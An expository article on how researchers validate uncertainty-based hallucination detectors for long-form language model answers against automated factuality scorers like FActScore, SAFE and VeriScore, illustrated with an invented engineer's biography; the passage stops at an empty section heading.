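# Validating hallucination detectors for long-form generation against independent factuality scorers

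## What is being validated, and why a second instrument is needed

Large language models often answer a question with several paragraphs, such as a scientist's biography or an account of what a medical guideline recommends. Researchers call this long-form generation, as opposed to short-form answering, where the reply is a single name, date or number. Long answers commonly contain hallucinations, loosely defined as statements that read plausibly but are wrong. A hallucination detector assigns an uncertainty score to a statement, a sentence or a whole answer to flag likely errors. Validating a detector means checking whether statements with high uncertainty scores are wrong more often than the rest.

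Hallucination rates depend heavily on the questions asked. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of around 1% for OpenAI's GPT-5 models on LongFact, a benchmark of well-documented topics. On *HalluHard*'s own harder questions about law, medicine, research and code, the best system tested had a rate of about 30%, even with web search. Models also hallucinate when they are given the source text. *GauntletScore* (2026), a paper on automated fact-checking, cites a summarization leaderboard from October 2026 on which the newest models from four leading companies had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

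"Hallucination" has no agreed meaning. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They want to reserve the term for confident errors, which would exclude an answer like "I am not sure, but maybe 1911". When they re-tested 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination, the detection methods flagged openly hesitant answers more often than confidently wrong ones. A detector can therefore do well on a test that combines the two and still miss the confident errors, which readers are least likely to notice.

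In practice, most work on long-form generation counts a statement as an error if a chosen outside source does not support it. This rule is checkable, but it also counts a true statement as an error if the source omits it.

### Why one verdict per answer is too coarse

In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies by ChatGPT and other systems against Wikipedia. They found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. An all-or-nothing verdict gives zero both to an answer that is two-thirds right and to one that is a tenth right.

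This problem gets worse as answers get longer. ChatGPT's biographies in that study contained about 35 pieces of information each. If every piece had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, only about one biography in six would be free of error. A single verdict on each biography would mark the other five as wrong without showing where the errors are. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of uncertainty scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. A question like "Who is George Orwell?" calls for many statements, and a single score cannot show which are correct.

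The choice of unit can change which model looks better. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published error rates for real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled. Its o3 model did very slightly better than GPT-4o on individual claims, getting 12.7% wrong compared with 12.9%. But o3 did worse when whole answers were counted, because 22.0% of its answers contained at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% of GPT-4o's.

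Researchers first split a long answer into claims, or atomic facts, which are short statements that each carry one piece of information. "She studied in Munich and designed a bridge" contains two claims, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

### The detector and the factuality scorer

The generator is the model whose answers are being checked. A detector usually works only from the generator's behaviour. In the method most relevant here, the researcher asks the generator the same question several more times, with some randomness in word choice, and the detector measures how well the new answers support each claim in the original. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes three steps: split the answer into claims or sentences, score each one, and combine the scores if an overall score is needed.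 Other detectors use the probabilities the generator assigned to its own words, or signals from inside the network. None of these methods needs an encyclopedia or a search engine.

The output is an uncertainty score or, turned the other way up, a confidence score. High confidence means low uncertainty.

A factuality scorer checks an answer against outside text. It too splits the answer into claims, but it then retrieves passages from a reference text, such as a Wikipedia article or search results, and a person or another language model judges whether those passages support each claim. That judgment is the claim's label. The standard example is FActScore, introduced by Min and colleagues. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that some claims can't be checked this way. No passage can settle a claim like "His achievements were heroic", so careful studies leave such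 claims out.

A factuality scorer can check claims against real sources, but it is only as good as the text it can find, and people often ask a model questions precisely because no article neatly answers them. A detector is useful in these cases because it can run anywhere the generator can. However, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) states that methods based on consistency can fail when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. Kang and colleagues give the example of asking a model how many goals Messi has scored this year. Without fresh information, it may keep giving an outdated figure with no rise in uncertainty.

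A detector therefore measures something about the generator, and whether that something goes along with truth is an empirical question.

### Where the labels come from

*Position* (2026), a critique of the whole field of uncertainty measurement, observes that there is no direct ground truth for how uncertain a model should be. It adds that evaluators use correctness instead, expecting uncertainty to be high where the answer is wrong. Every validation therefore depends on a set of correctness labels, and flaws in those labels directly affect how the detector is judged.

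People are the obvious source of labels, but labeling by hand is expensive and slow. Min and colleagues paid about $4 for each biography. Fan and colleagues had two postgraduates annotate some 120 claims from ten answers about research papers, which took around ten hours because the annotators had to understand the papers first. A validation study needs far more labels. Bouchard and colleagues used 900 questions and five generators, with roughly 25 claims per answer, for a total of more than 100,000 claims. Labeling them would cost about $18,000 at Min's rate, or take over 9,000 hours at the pace of Fan's annotators. The true figure for that study would be closer to the lower estimate, because biographies are easier to check than research papers, but every new generator or set of questions would need new labels.

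Researchers therefore use automated factuality scorers for the labelling, but these scorers make mistakes. Fan and colleagues compared several with their annotators on whether the cited source contained the claimed content. SAFE, a widely used scorer that works from Google search snippets, matched the human consensus on 81.8% of claims. Their own scorer, which opens the full documents, matched it on 87.9%. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The sample was only ten answers on difficult material, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, both scorers disagreed with the human consensus on more than one claim in ten, so their labels are far from an exact measure of factuality.

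The detector can be wrong, so researchers need to check it against a second instrument, the factuality scorer. The scorer can also be wrong, and researchers observe only how far the two agree, which does not settle whether the detector is correct.

### Two thermometers in the same sunlight

Suppose two thermometers from different makers, one alcohol and one electronic, hang on a south-facing wall. The air is at 20 degrees, but both read 26 because the sun is shining on them, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

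The thermometers had a shared bias, which is a tendency to err on the same cases for the same reason. Some authors call it mutual bias. It came from where the thermometers hung, so using different makers and mechanisms did not prevent it.

What the owner wanted was conditional independence. Two instruments are conditionally independent if, once the true answer is known, the output of one tells nothing further about the output of the other. In symbols, for a detector's score *s*, a scorer's label *l* and the truth *t*:

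P(*s*, *l* | *t*) = P(*s* | *t*) × P(*l* | *t*)

The phrase "once the true answer is known" matters because two good thermometers in the shade also rise and fall together, simply because both follow the air temperature. They are conditionally independent if their readings are unrelated after allowing for that temperature. Readings on the sunny wall remain related. If the air is at 20 degrees and the first thermometer reads 26, the second probably reads high too. Conditional independence does not make an instrument accurate, since two poor thermometers can be wrong for unrelated reasons.

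Answer length can bias both a detector and the labels used to test it. One simple uncertainty score multiplies the probabilities of all the words in an answer. Each probability is below 1, so longer answers come out as less certain. Some automatic methods for labelling short answers count the words shared with a reference answer, and these tend to mark long replies as wrong. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, showed that these two biases reinforce each other. Under such labels, counting the words in an answer looked like a competitive detector, but it ranked last when a language model did the grading. They also warn that using the same language model in the detector and as the grader is likely to make their errors correlated.

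Label errors unrelated to the detector's scores do less damage. They make the comparison noisier and can pull a good detector's result towards chance, but they do not systematically favour one detector over another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) makes the same distinction between random label noise and systematic bias.

### Three measures

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. Three correct claims and two incorrect ones make six such pairs, and if the detector orders only five of them properly, with no ties, AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. In practice, "correct" means "labelled correct", so label errors can affect the AUROC.

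AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks correct claims above incorrect ones. Calibration measures how closely its stated confidence matches the share of claims at that confidence that are correct. If a detector is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it scores 0.8 are correct. A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If it gives 0.51 to every correct claim and 0.50 to every incorrect one, its AUROC is a perfect 1 but its calibration is poor. If it gives 0.7 to every claim in a collection where 70% are correct, it is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Many raw scores, as Kang and colleagues note, are not on a scale from 0 to 1, and these should not be read as probabilities.

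Cohen's kappa concerns graders. It measures the agreement between two of them after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Subtracting chance agreement matters most when nearly all claims deserve the same label. Two graders who each randomly mark 90% of claims as supported would still agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. The percentages from Fan and colleagues are raw agreement, without this correction.

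### A worked example

An invented case will make the later steps concrete. Someone asks a generator for a short biography of Ilse Varnholt, an engineer who never existed outside this example, and receives three sentences:

*Ilse Varnholt was a civil engineer, born in Lübeck. She studied in Munich and designed the Karsee Bridge. She won the Halder Medal and died in 1987.*

The answer splits into six claims:

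- **c1:** Ilse Varnholt was a civil engineer.
- **c2:** Ilse Varnholt was born in Lübeck.
- **c3:** Ilse Varnholt studied in Munich.
- **c4:** Ilse Varnholt designed the Karsee Bridge.
- **c5:** Ilse Varnholt won the Halder Medal.
- **c6:** Ilse Varnholt died in 1987.

The same person then asks the generator the same question five more times and keeps the answers, a1 to a5. Each is another short biography of Varnholt and may repeat, contradict or omit a claim from the first answer. In the example, an encyclopedia article about her exists, but the generator cannot consult it.

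A detector scores claims c1 to c6 using only the answers a1 to a5. A factuality scorer, which never sees those answers, labels the same six claims from the encyclopedia article. The researcher compares the scores with the labels over many such biographies, since six claims are too few to support a conclusion, and then allows for labels that are wrong. Only then is it worth testing whether the two instruments agree because both follow the facts of Varnholt's life or because the same source of error affects both.

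## What long-form uncertainty scores measure

A researcher can score the six claims about Ilse Varnholt in several ways that use different inputs. The inputs matter for validation because a detector and a factuality scorer can share a bias only if something influences both.

### Comparing a claim with whole answers

The most direct method counts the sampled answers that support the claim. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is. For example, the sentence "The Lübeck-born engineer Ilse Varnholt died in 1990" entails c2, contradicts c6 and is neutral about c4. A natural language inference (NLI) model, a classifier often far smaller than the generator, usually makes this judgment. It takes a text and a claim and returns a probability for each of the three relations.

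Bouchard and colleagues define claim-response entailment as the average probability, over *m* sampled answers *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, that the answer entails the claim *s*:

confidence(*s*) = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ P(*y*ⱼ entails *s*)

Suppose the NLI model is always certain, so that each probability is 1 or 0. The five extra answers about Varnholt then give these scores:

| Claim | Answers that entail it | Confidence |
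|---|---|---|
| c1: civil engineer | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| c2: born in Lübeck | 4 of 5 | 0.8 |
| c3: studied in Munich | 3 of 5 | 0.6 |
| c4: designed the Karsee Bridge | 2 of 5 | 0.4 |
| c5: won the Halder Medal | 1 of 5 | 0.2 |
| c6: died in 1987 | 0 of 5 | 0.0 |

The average, 0.5, can serve as a score for the whole biography.

This method is a small variation on LUQ (long-text uncertainty quantification), which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Luq*, introduced for sentences and then extended to claims. LUQ leaves out the neutral option and uses

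P(entails) / (P(entails) + P(contradicts))

The scores differ when a sampled answer doesn't address the claim. Suppose an answer never mentions a medal, and the NLI model gives c5 probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.96 for neutral. Claim-response entailment scores this answer 0.02, close to maximum uncertainty. LUQ scores it 0.5, and a third version, 1 − P(contradicts), scores it 0.98.

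LUQ compares each answer in turn with the others, averages the support its sentences get from them, and reports one uncertainty score for the whole prompt. The score shows whether the generator's biographies of Varnholt vary a lot, but it doesn't identify which claims are doubtful.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) presents the same choice about silence as a comparison of two formulas. The first divides the number of supporting answers by the total number of answers. The second divides it by the number of answers that either support or conflict with the claim. One of the five answers supports c5. If the other four never mention a medal, the formulas give 0.2 and 1.0. If the other four each name a different medal, both give 0.2. If all five answers are silent about a claim, the second formula is 0/0 and gives no score.

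If a detector treats the omission of a claim as uncertainty about it, the score depends on how often the generator mentions that claim. Most biographies mention a profession, but few mention a minor prize. Encyclopedia articles also leave out minor facts, so the detector can give low confidence to a true but obscure claim and the scorer can mark it "not supported", making the same error.

The detector and the scorer might also share errors if they use the same NLI model to decide whether a text supports a claim. For example, both might wrongly count "worked on the Karsee Bridge" as support for the claim that Varnholt designed it. Bouchard and colleagues used a small NLI model for the detector and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the grading, which makes identical errors less likely.

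### Matching sentence to sentence

NLI models can struggle when one of the two texts is long. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tried splitting each sampled answer into sentences, comparing the original sentence with every one of them, and keeping the best match:

confidence(*s*) = (1/*m*) × Σⱼ max P(*s′* entails *s*), where *s′* runs over the sentences of *y*ⱼ

As in LUQ, their version leaves out the neutral option when computing this probability. Other versions replace entailment with a measure of similarity in meaning, which can give a high score to conflicting claims such as "born in Kiel" and "born in Lübeck".

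Sentence boundaries affect the result too. Varnholt's original biography contains the sentence "She studied in Munich and designed the Karsee Bridge." If a sampled answer splits these facts into two sentences, the whole answer entails the original sentence, but neither sentence entails it alone. The best match is then poor even though the two answers agree completely.

Matching claims instead of sentences would avoid this, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of claims. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, each question needs about 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons. Bouchard and colleagues left this version out because it would have required roughly 25 times as much computation as matching sentences.

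### Treating claims and answers as a graph

Simple counting gives many ties, because with five samples a claim can have only six scores. *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) gets finer distinctions by looking at which claims appear together. The method samples several answers, splits them into claims, and merges claims that mean the same thing. It then draws a graph with a node for each answer and each claim, and lines connecting each answer to the claims it entails.

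The number of lines at a claim is its degree centrality, which is the support count again. Closeness centrality also takes account of the rest of the graph. In a graph of *N* nodes that all connect, it is

closeness(*s*) = (*N* − 1) / Σᵥ *d*(*s*, *v*)

where *d*(*s*, *v*) is the number of lines on the shortest path from the claim to node *v*. A correction handles graphs that fall into separate pieces.

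The Varnholt example can show the difference. Suppose a1 entails c1 to c5, a2 entails c1 to c4, and so on down to a5, which entails only c1. This gives the counts in the table. Suppose also that only a1 says she taught in Zurich, and only a5 says she was a painter. Each of these two claims has one supporting answer, so counting gives them the same score.

The graph has 14 nodes: the original answer, five samples, six original claims and two new ones. The Zurich claim is two steps from each of c1 to c5, because a1 contains them all. Its distances add up to 34, so its closeness is 13/34, or 0.38. The painter claim is two steps from c1 but four from every other claim. Its distances add up to 42, so its closeness is 0.31.

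Jiang and colleagues checked why this helps and found that false claims tend to lie further from the other claims than true ones do. A claim's score therefore depends partly on which other claims it appears with. This can mislead, since a false claim that usually appears beside well-known facts will look central. In their set-up, the generator also merged the claims and judged entailment, so its errors could affect the score at those steps too.

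### Turning a claim back into a question

A sampled biography may not mention Varnholt's birthplace, but the researcher can ask about it directly. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, built a long-form detector on this idea. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer.
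3. The generator gives three new short answers to each question.
4. The detector groups these answers and the original claim by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups.
5. It averages the entropies over the six questions.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of outcomes is. Semantic entropy applies it to meanings, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer:

SE = −Σᵢ P(*C*ᵢ) ln P(*C*ᵢ)

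*C*ᵢ is a group of answers with the same meaning. In the simplest version, P(*C*ᵢ) is the share of answers in that group. Suppose the question is "Where was Ilse Varnholt born?" and the new answers are Lübeck, Lübeck and Kiel. The original claim was also Lübeck, so three of the four answers match, and the entropy is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.56. It would be 0 if all four agreed and ln 4, or about 1.39, if all four differed.

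The grouping can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. The method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. For biographies, however, Farquhar and colleagues found that the main source of errors was writing suitable questions.

Bouchard and colleagues explain why this is hard, using the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" But Ryan is a comedian, writer, presenter, actress and singer, so a generator can give five different correct answers. The detector then measures high entropy and flags a true claim. "Who worked as an actor?" has thousands of correct answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but the question contains the answer, so a consistent "yes" is weak evidence for the claim.

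Splitting the text into very small claims causes this problem. The original sentence listed all five professions, and the question "What professions did Katherine Ryan hold?" has a single complete answer. Farquhar and colleagues used somewhat larger units, which may be one reason the method worked better for them. A scorer could easily check the claim against Ryan's encyclopedia article, so this weakness makes the detector look worse in a comparison and is unlikely to create false agreement.

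What a score measures also depends on whether the generator sees its earlier text when it answers a question. Farquhar and colleagues show it the text so far before asking it for a new answer, so an earlier mistake can influence the reply. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026), in *IUQ*, ask each question in a separate session without that text. They give the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a life story to fit. The sampled biographies tell similar stories, so comparing them shows little uncertainty, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked only about the profession.

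Their method, interrogative uncertainty quantification, writes up to three questions for each claim. A model then estimates how far the new answers contradict the claim and everything before it in the biography. One minus the average contradiction is the claim's faithfulness, *F*. Doubt about one claim also carries over to later ones, with a weight that shrinks with distance:

*W*(*c*ᵢ) = Σⱼ≤ᵢ (1 − *F*(*c*ⱼ)) × e^(−λ(*i* − *j*))

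If c1 has a faithfulness of 0.4 and λ is 1, it contributes 0.6 to its own weight, 0.22 to c2's and 0.08 to c3's. This makes sense for biographies, where a wrong profession tends to lead to errors in what follows.

The paper then multiplies *W* by the share of sampled answers that entail the claim and calls the product uncertainty. Taken literally, this formula gives an uncertainty of 0 to a claim that no sample supports. The product makes sense only if both factors rise or both fall as uncertainty increases, so anyone reusing the method should check the code as well as the formula.

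### Token probabilities

A generator writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives each possible next token a probability. These numbers come with the original answer, so no sampling is needed. The probability of a whole passage *t*₁ to *t*ₗ is the product

P(*t*₁ … *t*ₗ) = Πᵢ P(*t*ᵢ | everything before *t*ᵢ)

This is the length-sensitive score from the work by Santilli and colleagues. Perplexity reduces its bias against long answers by averaging:

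perplexity = exp(−(1/*L*) × Σᵢ ln P(*t*ᵢ | everything before *t*ᵢ))

Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 have a product of 0.36 and a perplexity of about 1.41. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model gave every token a probability of 1. Maximum token entropy is the entropy at the point in the passage where the probabilities of the possible next tokens were most spread out. To score a claim, the researcher first has to find the words in the original answer that express it.

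*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) considers six measures of this type for scoring claims, so they are still in use. These measures require the probabilities, which some commercial models do not provide.

Token probabilities combine uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about wording. A generator may assign nearly all its probability to Varnholt being an engineer but split it between "was a civil engineer" and "worked as a civil engineer". Claim-conditioned probability is meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty by identifying the tokens that carry the meaning and examining the alternatives to them.

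The effect of context is harder to remove. Each word's probability depends on the words before it, so once a biography has called someone an engineer, "bridge" becomes likely whether or not the person ever designed one. An invented story can therefore have high probabilities everywhere except at its first error.

### Asking a model how sure it is

A researcher can also ask the generator to rate its confidence in each claim, either as it lists the claims or in a later step. *Atomic Calibration* uses a scale from 0 to 10. For a related score, P(True), the researcher asks the model whether a claim is true or false and takes the probability of the token "True". If the model's probabilities are hidden, the researcher can ask several times and take the share of positive replies. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 ten times. Developers can also train a model to give better confidence scores. *Think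 Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains one to attach a confidence to each claim as it reasons.

Self-reported confidence scores depend partly on how the question is worded. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept 99 short trivia answers fixed and asked two models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, about them again in different words. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they then subtracted from one. Scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. If such a threshold is used to decide which claims to check, rewording the question would change some of the claims selected.

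P(True) is the detector here most like a grader, except that a grader is given a reference text. The warning from Santilli and colleagues about using one model as both detector and grader therefore applies most directly to P(True), especially if the grader relies on knowledge from training when the reference text is unclear.

### Probes on hidden states

As a model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier that someone trains to predict errors from these numbers. The simplest kind, which *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) uses as a baseline, is

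P(error) = σ(*w* · *h*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *h* is the hidden state and *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

The position of *h* affects what the probe can measure. Before the answer begins, the hidden state reflects only the question, so the probe predicts whether the model tends to get this sort of question wrong. After the answer, the hidden state can also reflect what the model wrote. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) scores every token, which makes it possible to highlight a suspect name or date as the text appears.

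*Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation* (Han, Band et al., 2025) also tested probes on text generated by another model, using the hidden states of smaller open models that had processed the text. Such a probe cannot be measuring the generator's own uncertainty, so it must be using something in the text or in the smaller model's information about the subject.

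What a probe learns depends mainly on its training labels. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2026) trains a probe to predict the share of sampled answers that fail to support a given stretch of text. The trained probe needs no samples, but because it imitates a consistency score, it will tend to miss the errors that score misses. A probe trained on a factuality scorer's labels can likewise learn that scorer's mistakes.

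### Why consistency is not truth

Detectors that compare samples rely on a generator's answers varying when it lacks the information. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong and arbitrary answers that may change if the model is sampled again. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as common misconceptions learned from its training data.

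If the training data confused Varnholt with an architect and she was never a civil engineer, all five samples could still repeat c1. Its confidence would then be 1.0, and drawing more samples would not reveal the error.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this problem with short questions about science and trivia. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as the original. Semantic entropy can barely detect these errors. If every wrong answer has an entropy of 0, a correct answer can at best tie with it. A tie counts as half, so if 90% of correct answers are also perfectly consistent, AUROC is 0.45. In tests on four open models, AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors and 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples.

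Detectors that do not compare samples also had trouble with the self-consistent errors. Token probabilities scored between 0.46 and 0.63 on them, and P(True) between 0.53 and 0.75. Probes scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 when trained and tested on the same set of questions, but they too did worse on these errors than on errors that varied between samples. Adding a method that doesn't use sampling therefore catches only some of the errors that consistency checks miss.

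This may matter more for larger models. Across nine models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, and so made up a growing share of the total. All nine models are now old, but Meyer and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their 2026 test. All three extra samples repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. These numbers are tiny, and three samples can agree by chance, so they show only that self-consistent errors still occur.

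Some repeated errors come from the context, like the invented life story in the *IUQ* example, and asking a separate question can expose them. Others are specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. A second model can therefore catch many of these mistakes, and Tan and colleagues improved their probes by adding a second model's hidden states.

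A factuality scorer can catch them too, provided its reference text is right. The detector gives c1 full confidence. If the encyclopedia describes Varnholt as an architect, the scorer labels c1 "not supported" and the detector's AUROC falls, as it should. If the encyclopedia contains the same mistake as the training data, the scorer labels c1 "supported" and the comparison counts the mistake as a success.

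## How a factuality scorer labels an answer

Min and colleagues designed FActScore for biographies, but most later factuality scorers follow the same pattern.

### From an answer to a score

FActScore has four steps:

1. A program cuts the answer into sentences, and a language model turns each sentence into a list of claims. The original version used InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022.
2. For each claim, a retrieval system picks the five most relevant passages from the person's English Wikipedia article. Each passage has at most 256 tokens.
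3. The grader, another language model, reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?"
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

If *A* is the list of claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the reference text, the score is

*f*(*y*) = (1/|*A*|) × Σ 1[*C* supports *a*], summed over the claims *a* in *A*

The bracket equals 1 if the reference text supports the claim and 0 if it does not. A generator's FActScore is the average of *f* over only the prompts it answers.

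Suppose the encyclopedia describes Varnholt as a civil engineer, born in Lübeck, who studied in Dresden, designed the Karsee Bridge and died in 1990. It never mentions a medal. A grader that makes no mistakes then gives these labels:

| Claim | What the article contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| c1: civil engineer | the same | supported |
| c2: born in Lübeck | the same | supported |
| c3: studied in Munich | Dresden | not supported |
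| c4: designed the Karsee Bridge | the same | supported |
| c5: won the Halder Medal | nothing | not supported |
| c6: died in 1987 | 1990 | not supported |

The score is 3/6, or 0.5. The article contradicts c3 and c6 but does not address c5. Varnholt may well have won the medal, but c5 would get the same label either way.

### Three assumptions behind the score

Min and colleagues list three assumptions:

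- Nobody could dispute whether the reference text supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
- Statements in the reference text do not conflict or overlap.

They chose biographies and Wikipedia because the assumptions roughly hold there, but some claims about people are still debatable. When two of their annotators labeled a claim differently, about 70% of these disagreements were over claims that people could reasonably read in different ways. For example, one claim was that the actor Chadwick Boseman "was a producer". He wasn't known as one, but he did produce a music video.

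Equal weighting is the easiest assumption to criticize. If the answer got Varnholt's profession wrong, it would lose a sixth of the score, the same as if it got a minor prize wrong. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) proposes measures that give important claims more weight. The formula also ignores omissions, so an answer containing only c1 would score a perfect 1.

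The human annotators in the FActScore study could mark a claim as irrelevant, for example because it described a different person or depended on an earlier mistake. These claims count against the generator in the published scores. PerplexityAI, a system that answers from web search, scored 71.5% on this basis. It would have scored about 85% without the irrelevant claims, because many of its errors were claims, some of them true, copied from search results that had little to do with the person in question.

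### What "less than 2%" means

To test the automatic scorer, Min and colleagues first had people do the same job. They sampled 183 people with Wikipedia articles, varying in fame and in the part of the world they came from, and asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI for a biography of each. Freelancers corrected the list of claims that InstructGPT had extracted, and a separate group of fact-checkers labelled the claims against Wikipedia. For a tenth of the data, two fact-checkers labelled each biography, and they agreed on 96% of the claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

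The paper reports that the automatic scorer comes within 2% of the human result. This figure is the difference between two average scores, not the share of claims with a wrong label. It also takes the best grader for each generator. The averages, in percent, were:

| Grader | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5 | 58.3 | 71.5 |
| LLaMA with passages | 56.6 | 75.4 | 71.6 |
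| LLaMA with passages and word check | 41.1 | 58.7 | 61.6 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6 | 65.1 | 72.3 |
| Coin flip | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The word check hides each token of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that token is. The combined method labels a claim "supported" only if both LLaMA and the word check accept it. The combined method was off by 1.4 and 0.4 points for the first two generators but by 9.9 points for PerplexityAI. No grader stayed within 2 points for all three. Because a researcher with a new generator can't know in advance which grader will suit it, the paper recommends running two graders.

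Errors on single claims can also cancel out. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, of which 70 deserve the label "supported". If the grader wrongly rejects 15 of these and wrongly accepts 15 of the other 30, its score is correct even though 30 of its labels are wrong. For InstructGPT and ChatGPT, the coin flip in the table came closer to the human score than LLaMA with passages did, which shows that the average score is a weak test of a grader.

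The paper's appendix has the figures that matter more for validating a detector. They use F1, which combines two shares: how many of the claims the grader rejects deserve rejection (precision, *P*), and how many of the claims that deserve rejection it finds (recall, *R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

On PerplexityAI's biographies, LLaMA with passages came within 0.1 points of the human average, but its F1 was 51%. ChatGPT with passages had the highest F1 for all three generators, at 88%, 80% and 66%. But its averages were too high for InstructGPT and ChatGPT, because most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia did not support. These graders date from 2023 and current models probably make fewer mistakes, but a small error in the average is still weak evidence that the individual labels, which researchers compare a detector against, are correct.

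### Which claims, which source, which grader

Later scorers keep FActScore's steps but make different choices at each one.

| Scorer | Claims it checks | Reference text | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | all | Wikipedia | ChatGPT or LLaMA |
| SAFE | all that pass a relevance check | Google results | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| VeriScore | verifiable ones only | Google results | GPT-4o or a fine-tuned Llama 3 |
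| OpenFActScore | all | Wikipedia | Gemma |

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) appeared with the LongFact questions, which cover 38 topics, so their answers cannot be checked against biographical articles alone. It extracts claims with a version of FActScore's prompt, replaces vague references such as "she" with names, and drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that a search engine suits questions about current facts, while a fixed collection of texts is better for testing whether a model departs from its training data.

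Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object in *VERISCORE* that SAFE and FActScore try to check everything. SAFE extracted claims like "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number" from ordinary text. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. Its extractor reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can fill in names and dates.

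Three annotators tested this approach by comparing lists of claims from 120 texts, and they preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgments. The comparison favoured VeriScore somewhat, because the annotators were told to choose the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. It also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. The result is good evidence that FActScore's extraction prompt works poorly outside biographies, but it doesn't measure how the complete SAFE pipeline performs.

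SAFE and VeriScore also change the final formula to penalise short answers. If *S* is the number of supported claims, *P* is the share of claims that have support, and *K* is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer, then

*R* = min(*S*/*K*, 1) and F1@*K* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

In Song and colleagues' tests, *K* was 26 for biographies. The short biography of Varnholt has *P* = 0.5 and *R* = 3/26, so it scores 0.19 instead of 0.5. Both scores come from the same six labels, so the change affects rankings of generators but not a claim-by-claim test of a detector.

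*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaces the commercial models with ones that anyone can download, using Olmo to extract claims and Gemma to grade them. On existing biographies from ten generators, its scores correlated with the original ones at over 0.99, but the levels were very different. GPT-4's biographies scored 73% with ChatGPT as the grader, 60% with LLaMA and the word check, and 50% with the open models.

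The first two of these scores used the same extraction method, so the two graders must have disagreed on at least 13% of the claims in an average biography. Two scorers' results can therefore correlate almost perfectly across generators even when the scorers label many claims differently.

### How splitting changes the score

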